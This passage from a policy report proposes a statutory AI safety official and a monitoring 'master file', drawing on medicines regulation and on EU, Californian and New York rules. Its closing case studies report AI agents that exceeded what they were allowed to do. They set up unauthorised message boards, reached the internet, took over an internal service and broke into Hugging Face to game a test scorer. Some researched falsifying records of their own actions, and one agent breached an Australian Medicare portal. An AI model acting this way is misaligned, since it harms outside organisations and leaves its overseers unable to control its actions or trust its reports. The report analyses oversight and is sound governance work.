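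But the cases show that resignation is a costly and clumsy way to warn the public. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached 100 million people, but a post can't give a regulator continuing access to a company's test results. Someone who resigns can also no longer check whether anything improves.

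SB 53 might not have helped either of them much. Robinson was probably among the employees it protects, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon may not have been. Even Robinson would have found it hard to present "we launch too quickly" as evidence of a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger. A safety official required to send the regulator regular information could report the same problem more usefully, for example by showing that testing time had fallen from six weeks to two over the last four releases.

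### Who has proposed a statutory official?

Proposals for stronger internal roles predate these laws. In 2023, Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued that frontier developers needed an internal audit function independent of senior management that reported to the board. It would look for weak risk management and could receive whistleblowers' reports. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows work down, can be captured by management, and depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices.

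California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance with a safety protocol. Early versions also required a certification under penalty of perjury. Start-up investors, including Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to prison, but Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, disputed this. Legislators later removed the perjury provision. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

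The idea has survived mainly in the EU code, which provides for a monitoring executive and internal assurance. No current bill in the EU or the United States appears to propose licensing an individual safety official or copying the QPPV.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead suggests legislation built on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and controls on the overall pace of development. The embedded evaluators would be outsiders with access to the company similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the industry.

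An embedded evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for promotion and can report what a safety official's managers would prefer to keep quiet. But the official could order staff to fix a broken monitor or tell a contractor to send its data sooner, which an evaluator can't do. A developer could have both, and the evaluator would be well placed to notice if the official had no real authority.

According to The News International, Robinson thinks the problem is OpenAI's culture and not a missing rule. This is an objection to a statutory official, because a law that makes a company appoint someone can't make its managers listen to that person. His preferred model, the nuclear power plant, relies on layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

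But nuclear regulators also license individuals. In the United States, nobody may operate a reactor's controls without a personal licence from the regulator. Robinson does not appear to have proposed this for AI. It would be difficult to copy directly, because reactor operators follow tested procedures for a known design, while much of the work at a frontier developer involves systems whose behaviour nobody fully understands.

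Developers could also object that a named official would duplicate the work of bodies they already have. Lawmakers could address this by letting an existing officer who met its conditions take the role. Personal fines might cause the same recruitment problem as in British finance.

### What a QPPV-like role would need

The table sets out a possible role and compares each clause with the QPPV rules.

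| Clause | What an AI law could require | Does the QPPV have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Released models, and powerful models in internal use | Partly: the role centres on licensed medicines |
| Competence | Relevant experience, no control of research or products, and a period in which the regulator can object | Partly: the company judges competence and the regulator has no prior say |
| Data | Access to all monitoring data, with enough staff to examine it | Mostly: some of the access rights are only guidance |
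| Deputies | A trained deputy on duty at all times, with the same powers | Partly: a back-up is required, but has no power to stop sales |
| Dismissal | No penalty for doing the job, and an explanation to the regulator after any removal | No |
| Regulator | A duty to report serious risks and serious disagreements | Partly: nothing requires a report when managers reject advice |
| Pause | Power to restrict a model for a short time | No |

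#### Scope and competence

A developer might finish training a model in March and release it in July, and in the meantime use thousands of copies to write its software and run its experiments. If the law covered only released models, the safety official would have no authority over the model during those four months, even though it could already damage the company's systems or reach other people's systems over the internet.

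The official should therefore cover any model that works with substantial autonomy inside the company. SB 53 already requires developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use, and Anthropic's Risk Reports must include some internal models, at least those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Small experiments that cannot reach outside systems could be exempt, since otherwise the official would spend much of their time on models that pose almost no danger.

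AI developers have no established profession from which to recruit safety officials. A good candidate might have investigated security breaches, tested models for dangerous abilities or run safety systems in aviation. A law that required a particular degree would therefore exclude some of the best people. The law could instead require several years of relevant experience and give the regulator 30 days to object to an appointment. The regulator would need its own experts to assess appointees properly in that time.

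The official should not also run research or product development. They might have less influence as a result, because executives often listen most closely to colleagues who bring in money or build the models. Direct access to the board would partly compensate for that.

#### Data and deputies

A right of access can be worth very little without staff. Suppose Elena is the safety official at a developer whose users have 50 million conversations a day, and an automated monitor flags one in 10,000 as possibly dangerous. She has ten reviewers who can each read 80 conversations a day. They can examine

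$$\frac{10 \times 80}{50{,}000{,}000 / 10{,}000} = \frac{800}{5{,}000} = 16\%$$

of the flagged conversations. Elena can legally read all of them, but in practice nobody reads the other 84%. She therefore needs authority over how the company chooses the sample, and the law should require managers to give written reasons if they refuse her request for more reviewers.

Elena would also handle private conversations, which often contain more personal information than a case report about jaundice. The company could remove names before review and log every time someone opened a full conversation. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no records, so she couldn't inspect their conversations. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such customers must do some monitoring themselves.

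Deputies matter more at AI developers than at drug companies. A QPPV usually has days to submit a serious case, but an AI agent with access to a company's computers can do a lot of damage in an hour. Elena's deputy should be able to do everything she can, including pausing a model at any hour. Round-the-clock cover takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, so even a minimal rota needs about five people.

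#### Dismissal and the line to the regulator

A clause protecting safety officials from dismissal could start from the protection that data protection officers already have. At an AI developer, it should also cover shares. Employees can hold much of their wealth in company equity, and a safety official who might lose it after an argument with the chief executive has a strong reason to stay quiet. A law could let the official keep any shares due that year unless the company proved misconduct.

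Alleged misconduct would still be difficult to handle, because a developer has good reasons to protect model designs and customers' data but could also use confidentiality as an excuse to remove a critic. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The law should state exactly what the official may send to the regulator. If the company dismisses the official or abolishes the official's post or department, the law should require it to explain why to the regulator within a few days.

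The law should require Elena to report to the regulator, rather than just permit her to. Her managers may regard an optional report as disloyal, but they can hardly blame her for a required one. She should have to report when she finds a serious risk, and also when managers reject her written advice on one. The regulator would then hear about a disagreement while there was still time to act.

A duty to report every disagreement would produce too many reports, and managers might avoid asking Elena for advice in writing. The law could limit the duty to risks of death, major damage or loss of control over a model, and let her start the process by writing to the chief executive. The law would also have to name an authority that could read the report and act on it.

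#### The power to pause

A mistaken pause would usually do less harm than wrongly withdrawing a medicine, because an AI developer can often return its users to the previous version of a model within hours. If a pause would prevent the whole of some harm $H$ and costs $C$, it is worthwhile when the probability of the harm is

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose a fault in a coding agent could cause $200 million of damage over a weekend. If going back to the previous version would cost the company and its customers $2 million, Elena should pause the new one when she thinks the chance of this damage is above 1%. If no earlier version can do the work and the interruption would cost $40 million, the threshold rises to 20%. Elena won't know these numbers precisely, but the calculation shows why the law should encourage developers to keep an older version ready.

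The power should be narrow. Elena might be able to switch off one feature, return users to an earlier version or stop an internal project for up to 72 hours. After that, the chief executive or board would have to decide whether to continue the pause and send their reasons to the regulator. The executives would remain responsible for the product, but they could not ignore a warning over a weekend.

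Elena might still hesitate, because a wrong pause would be expensive and everyone would know who had ordered it. An official who fears for their job will probably pause too rarely, so the power to pause needs to come with the protection from dismissal. The power would also be useless for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, since the developer cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers.

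## What regulators can see inside AI developers

If Elena told a regulator that her managers had rejected her advice, the regulator would need a way to check both accounts. A drug inspector would do this by comparing the company's master file with its records. As of December 2026, AI regulators can read a lot about how developers test their models but much less about how they monitor them after release.

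### The documents developers must produce

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework covers the whole company, and the Model Report usually covers one model.

The framework describes in broad terms how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, and defines how much risk the company will accept and who is responsible for managing it. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, the company must also check whether it has followed the framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them. The code doesn't explicitly require the company to send this assessment to the AI Office.

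In the more detailed Model Report, the developer explains why the model's risks are acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It must include all the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each test, so AI Office staff can see what the model did as well as how it scored. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer sends an interim version. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines the case for the model's safety.

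California requires developers to publish much of this material. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it responds to incidents and manages risks from internal use. It must also publish a short transparency report with each new model. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

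New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It covers the same ten subjects, but the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Large developers must also file a statement naming three contacts who can answer officials' questions. Like the QPPV rules, this gives officials someone to contact at each company, but the contacts need not have any authority over safety.

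### How they compare with the master file

The table takes the main contents of a medicines master file and lists the nearest AI equivalents.

| Master file | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified person | Who holds each risk responsibility | Governance practices, plus three contacts in New York |
| Contractors | No list of monitoring contractors | No list |
| Data sources | High-level description of monitoring methods | How the developer identifies critical incidents |
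| Computer systems | Safeguards on the model, and their limits | How the developer applies safeguards |
| Performance of the monitoring | No required figures | No required figures |
| Audits | Yearly self-assessment and available outside reports | How far outsiders took part in risk assessments |
| Open deviations | Lapses and repair plans in the yearly self-assessment | None |
| Products | Model versions on the market or in use | A report on each new or substantially changed model |
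| Change log | Required for both documents | Changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Availability | Main documents go to the AI Office, which can request other records | Public website, with some redactions |

Most of these documents state policy. A developer can write in its framework that it monitors conversations for attempts to build weapons, and not say whether the monitor covers 95% of conversations or 40%. The American frameworks have the same weakness, but they carry more legal weight than a voluntary policy because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty in either state. The threat of a penalty gives developers a reason to keep their promises and to word them vaguely.

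The Model Report contains much more evidence, but most of it concerns the model. Suppose a developer tests whether its coding agent will attack a computer network and finds that it refuses 99% of the time. The AI Office cannot learn from that figure how quickly anyone would notice the other 1%. The developer must describe its safeguards, which may include filters on what users type and what the model writes, and their limitations. But no rule requires it to report how many alerts those filters raise or how long staff take to read them.

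The yearly self-assessment comes closest to describing how the system actually runs, because the developer must record where it departed from its policy. Developers must also keep detailed records of tests and safeguards for ten years. But they can keep supporting records in different parts of the company and compile them when the AI Office asks, whereas a drug company must have its master file ready at all times.

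### Which incidents they must report

The rules on incidents set firm deadlines.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | Same |
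| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Both states | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

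In the EU, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in a serious incident. The developer then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The European Commission has published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

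The two states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

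Suppose a coding agent breaks into a hospital supplier's network and causes $20 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. The developer would probably have five days to report the incident in the EU, but might not have to report it in California unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

Under the AI rules, regulators mostly receive reports of cases that are already serious, whereas in the medicines system one woman's jaundice is enough for a report. An AI regulator could therefore miss the pattern of minor failures that preceded a serious case. The EU code partly addresses this by asking developers to include related patterns and near misses in their incident reports, but those reports come only after a serious incident has happened.

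#### No published totals

There appears to be no published count of reports under any of these rules. The Cal OES page for California's reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites reports from developers and the public but gives no totals. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's annual reports start a year later. A low total could mean that models rarely cause critical incidents, that developers don't detect them, or that the definition excludes most of what goes wrong.

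### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

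Regulators' simplest power is to request documents. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask developers for the documents they must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could therefore ask for six months of alert figures, even though no rule requires developers to publish them.

The Commission can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate severe risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, a request for access must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines for refusing.

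The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets officials ask for source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model. Their access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. They can appoint independent experts to do the testing. They can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators did, so that the developer can't learn the test questions and train the model to pass.

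In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

These powers are strong, but evaluating a model is more like testing a tablet in a laboratory than inspecting a drug company. The access rules don't mention interviewing night-shift staff or tracing 20 alerts from the monitor to the person who closed them. The Commission could request the alert records under Article 91 and ask written questions about them, but it would depend on the developer to find the right records, whereas a drug inspector can choose cases on site and ask to see the originals.

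### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers in the EU, regarded the earlier supervision as very cooperative, so the requests were a clear change of approach.

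*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the European Commission's requests under the AI Act went to more than 30 developers. Some concerned the safety of advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that ten days after the Commission confirmed the requests, a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

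In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests followed incidents that summer in which the companies' agents got into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

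Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, and a developer may run an agent internally before selling anything.

There appears to be no public record of a completed model evaluation, a fine or a forced withdrawal under these powers. Four months is a short time, so this is weak evidence of whether the Commission will use them. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). The power to request documents is much less useful if officials don't know there is anything to ask about. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help.

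### Early access in the United States

The US government has no comparable inspection law for frontier models. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a think tank where Conner has led technology policy, makes the same argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calling the framework voluntary "in name only".

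This view rests largely on events in June. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A developer that saw this would have a strong reason to "volunteer" its next model.

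The opposing legal argument, made in an analysis in Just Security, is that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence and that the president could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress. If the government tried to block a model only because its developer refused to take part, the developer could therefore challenge the decision.

Both arguments can be right, because a company may comply with a demand it could defeat in court. A lawsuit takes months, during which the company might lose sales and government contracts. "De facto licensing" is probably a fair description of what the largest American developers experienced that summer. It fits open models less well, since the framework leaves them out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

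If the framework is a licence, it lacks many of a licence's useful parts. A drug company knows what evidence it must submit, can see the conditions on its licence and must monitor the medicine for as long as it sells it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the Anthropic withdrawal arbitrary because no formal tests or agreed thresholds preceded it. The known parts of the framework concern access before release. Tech Policy Press has published a call for the framework to include incident reporting and to cover changes developers make after the main training, but outsiders can't check whether it does while the text stays secret.

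### Outside evaluators

Some AI developers agreed to government testing before the executive order. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release since 2024, and other leading developers joined in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute prefers these agreements to a checkpoint required by law, which it fears a future administration could use as a political weapon. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models makes that fear understandable, although a law with published criteria and a right of appeal would make such misuse harder.

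The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, also depend on agreements with developers, because neither has the legal power to demand a model. Both have expertise that many regulators lack, and developers may talk to them more openly because neither can impose fines. But a developer can choose when they see a model, how long they have with it and which records they get. Conner also asks whether the secret American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK institute directly.

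The EU code makes part of this access a commitment. Unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed, its developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. The evaluators should also see the model's written reasoning, if available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

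This is valuable, and the medicines system has nothing quite like it. However, the evaluators have access to the model but not to the developer's alert queue. They might find that the model will help someone attack a power station and still not know whether the developer would notice a customer asking for that help.

### A master file for a deployed model

An AI master file could fill this gap. METR's template for a safety framework already has headings for monitoring methods, incident readiness and record keeping. A master file would add current figures and known failures.

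A similar file for an AI developer would need six main sections. The first would list data sources, such as automated monitors, user complaints and reports from security researchers. The second would give the share of activity that the monitors cover and describe what they miss. The third would record how many alerts they raise and how quickly people respond. The fourth would name the contractors and cloud hosts that do some of the work or hold some of the data. The last two would be a log of changes and a list of open deviations, as in the medicines file.

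Suppose Elena's company also sells a coding agent that customers use for two million sessions a day. Its entry for October 2026 might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Section | Entry for October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Automated monitor, user reports, outside security researchers, monthly summary from a cloud host |
| Coverage | 1.7 million of 2 million daily sessions (85%) |
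| Known gaps | 200,000 daily sessions under contracts that forbid storage, and 100,000 through a cloud host that does its own checks |
| Detection test | The monitor flagged 164 of 200 planted dangerous sessions (82%) |
| Alerts | 5,270 in the month, 4,743 of them (90%) reviewed within 24 hours |
| Contractors and hosts | A firm that reviews alerts at night, audited in March, and the cloud host, never audited |
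| Changes | New version of the agent on 12 October |
| Open deviation | The monitor could not read the agent's commands from 12 to 14 October (major) |

If the company reported only its response time, it would appear to be doing fairly well at 90%. But a dangerous session has to be in a part of the service that the monitor covers, and the monitor has to recognise it, before anyone can review it on time. If dangerous sessions are spread evenly and resemble the planted ones, the share that a person reviews within a day is

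$$0.85 \times 0.82 \times 0.90 \approx 0.63$$

So more than a third would not be reviewed in time. The true figure is probably higher, because people who want to misuse the agent have a reason to choose unmonitored parts of the service.

The deviation explains nearly half of the month's 527 late alerts. When the company updated the agent on 12 October, the commands it ran on customers' computers went into a new log that the monitor couldn't read. Alerts fell from about 170 a day to 90. An engineer noticed on 15 October, and two days later the company rescanned the stored sessions and found 240 more alerts, all of them late. Without the fault, the on-time rate would have been about 94%.

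An inspector could test most of this entry. They could plant 50 new dangerous sessions and count the alerts, or pick 20 old alerts and ask who closed them and why. They would probably also ask why nobody had audited a cloud host that handles 100,000 sessions a day.

The AI Office could already request every figure in the table, but a developer that had never measured its coverage would have little to send. The smallest useful reform would therefore be to make developers keep the file up to date and calculate these figures monthly. A revision of the code could add this requirement for companies that sign it, so lawmakers might not have to amend the AI Act.

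### Privacy, trade secrets and security

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and they may not want a government inspector to read the conversations. The master file needs to contain only totals, and inspectors can use planted sessions to test a monitor without reading anything a real user wrote.

Inspectors would still need some real cases, because a monitor might do well on planted examples and badly on real conversations. They could read a small random sample on the developer's premises, with names removed, and take no copies. These limits would reduce the intrusion but not remove it. Drug inspectors read patients' records on similar terms, but those patients or their doctors had reported a problem, whereas most people whose sessions an AI monitor flags have not.

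Regulators would still be unable to see conversations that a developer has promised not to store, but the file would show what share of sessions they make up. If that share rose from 10% to 40%, lawmakers would have better grounds for deciding whether the promise should have limits.

Trade secrets are easier to deal with. The Commission's rules require its outside experts to keep information confidential and secure, and officials must consider any links to developers when judging an expert's independence. Most of a master file would also be of limited use to competitors, who could not copy a model from its alert figures.

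The security problem is harder, because a list of what a monitor misses also shows how to avoid it. If a criminal or a foreign intelligence service stole the file, they could send their work through the 15% of sessions that nobody watches. The developer should therefore keep the detailed version on its own systems and let inspectors read it there, while the regulator holds only a summary. The rule that lets officials switch off logging also creates a risk, because a developer that can't see what an evaluator's account is doing may not notice if someone else is using it. An independent party could hold those logs instead.

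### Models that change every week

A tablet's formula may stay the same for 20 years, but a developer might change a model's instructions, tools or training every week, so an inspector who arrived in June could be examining a different product from the one that failed in April. Under the EU code's usual six-month cycle, a developer could make about 26 weekly changes between reports. It must update the Model Report before releasing a change that materially undermines its case for the model's safety, but the developer itself decides which changes meet that threshold.

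The monitoring system can change more slowly than the model. A master file would mainly describe how the company collects, reads and acts on alerts, and much of that might stay the same through ten model updates. The software that releases each update could add the date and version to the change log automatically. Staff would have to write an explanation only when an update affected what the monitor could detect or what the agent could do.

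The file would also need to record which version ran on which day. In the October fault, nobody could have connected the fall in alerts to the new version without both dates. The company should keep old versions for a few years so inspectors can rerun a test on the model that customers were using at the time.

### No agreed grades for failures

Drug inspectors grade their findings on a three-level scale, but AI regulators have no equivalent for monitoring failures. One developer might call three days of unreadable commands a minor fault because nobody was hurt, while another might call the same failure critical because an attack during those days could have gone unnoticed.

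The grades used for medicines are also vague, but inspectors still find them useful. AI regulators could start with the same three names, critical, major and minor, and publish examples of each, revising the examples as they learn from real cases. A critical failure might be one that let a dangerous act continue unnoticed, a major failure might be one that could have let this happen, and a minor failure might be an out-of-date contact list.

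Until regulators agree on grades, developers should record every interruption in the monitoring that lasts more than an hour, with its length and the number of sessions it affected. Regulators could then compare interruptions at different companies without relying on each company's description of how serious they were. This would produce more entries than the medicines rules now require, but a computer could generate most of them.

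### Too few inspectors

According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect. That is barely one person for each developer that received a request in August, and the staff also have to understand models that improve every few months.

The number of inspections need not be large, though, because few companies train the most capable models. Suppose ten developers each had one inspection a year, with four inspectors on site for 15 working days, and that preparation and writing the report took as long again. If an inspector works 200 days a year, the regulator would need

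$$\frac{10 \times 4 \times 15 \times 2}{200} = 6$$

full-time inspectors. Even if this estimate were too low by a factor of three, the work would require 18 people, which a regulator the size of the EU's could afford. New York plans to charge large developers for the cost of its new office, and other governments could do the same.

Finding qualified people would be harder than paying for the posts. Someone who can tell whether an AI monitor works could probably earn several times as much at a developer. Outside experts could help, but many of the best have recently worked with the companies they would inspect. The Commission has to take into account contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Regulators could also recruit financial auditors, security investigators and drug inspectors, who already have the skills to trace alerts through a company's records. A team of four might then need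 only one or two people who understand the model in depth.

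## How the arrangement would have fared in the AI incidents of 2026

The safety official and the AI master file can be tested against four incidents from 2026. In three, agents running on OpenAI's models did things nobody had authorised. In the fourth, a Claude model attacked a real software project while a British public body was testing the model.

For each incident, the useful questions are whether the rules would have covered it, what the official would have had to know and report, what the file would have shown beforehand, and whether an inspector could have found the weakness. A literal copy of the medicines system would cover only models on the market. The broader version described in the last two sections also covers powerful models in internal use and lets the official pause them for up to 72 hours. That version would probably have helped in two of the four incidents, might have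 helped in a third and would have made little difference in the fourth.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to find the most the models could do. The agents were meant to work alone and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

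The timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent posts the first message asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices both the message board and the internet access |
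| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the evaluation and its message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the evaluations after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
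| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

By the end of June, two groups of OpenAI employees had seen the message board. Yet the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. Since 1993, European law has required drug companies to collect safety information at a single point to prevent this kind of failure.

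A safety official would have given the team that noticed the board in May an obvious person to tell, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, the official or a deputy could have paused the run, with two weeks to spare. The takeover discovered on 5 July would have been a third warning. If the official had only a one-in-three chance of recognising the danger each time, the chance of recognising it at least once would be

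$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70$$

This treats the three judgements as independent, but they would not be. An official who dismissed the first warning might dismiss the others for the same reason, though one who remembered the first might take the second more seriously. The people who handled these warnings at OpenAI apparently did not have that advantage.

#### Would anyone have had to report it?

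An internal prototype model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. Duties that begin when a product goes on sale would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, was also involved, so lawyers could have argued for weeks about whether those duties applied to the incident.

The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches raises the same difficulty. If the code applied, and if the takeover found on 5 July was serious enough, the report was due by 10 July, one day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The AI Office could hardly have read it and acted in time. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due by 2 July, which would have left more time, but OpenAI's staff did not think the activity was serious enough to stop the run.

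California's definition fits poorly because nobody was hurt. Its closest provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that counts as evading the developer's monitoring.

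OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it linked its agents to the attack, and it told the public the next day, so a legal deadline could not have made these disclosures much faster.

#### What the file and an inspector would have found

OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it says this monitoring had focused on internal coding and covered research much less. A master file with an accurate coverage figure would have revealed the gap months earlier. An inspector could have confirmed it by planting a suspicious session in an evaluation and seeing whether anyone responded.

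OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI has refined its monitors using lessons from the incident. Even so, a day's warning would have been enough to stop the run if the person on duty had the authority.

The file would probably have missed another cause, the impossible tasks in the evaluation. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Mistakes in the test made at least some of the 198 impossible, so the agents kept looking for ways to cheat. A drug inspector's methods are good at finding lost reports and unread alerts, but they would not reveal that a task had no right answer.

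METR's visit gives some idea of what an inspector would add. Its three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The terms also excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR could therefore explain in detail how the agents cooperated, but its remit did not include finding out why the observation in May never reached the people who needed it, which is probably where a drug inspector would have started.

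METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have this concern, because they would not need an invitation.

Since the break-in, OpenAI has introduced round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts. It expects the teams who receive an alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also clarifying who can decide to stop an evaluation. These powers, which OpenAI can withdraw at any time, are much the same as those the proposed official and deputies would have. This supports the view that such powers were missing in June.

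The arrangement would likely have helped here, mainly by bringing the warnings together, but a version that covered only models on sale would probably have made no difference.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

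The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on the afternoon of 11 September. By 15 September, they had confirmed a weakness in the portal. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email.

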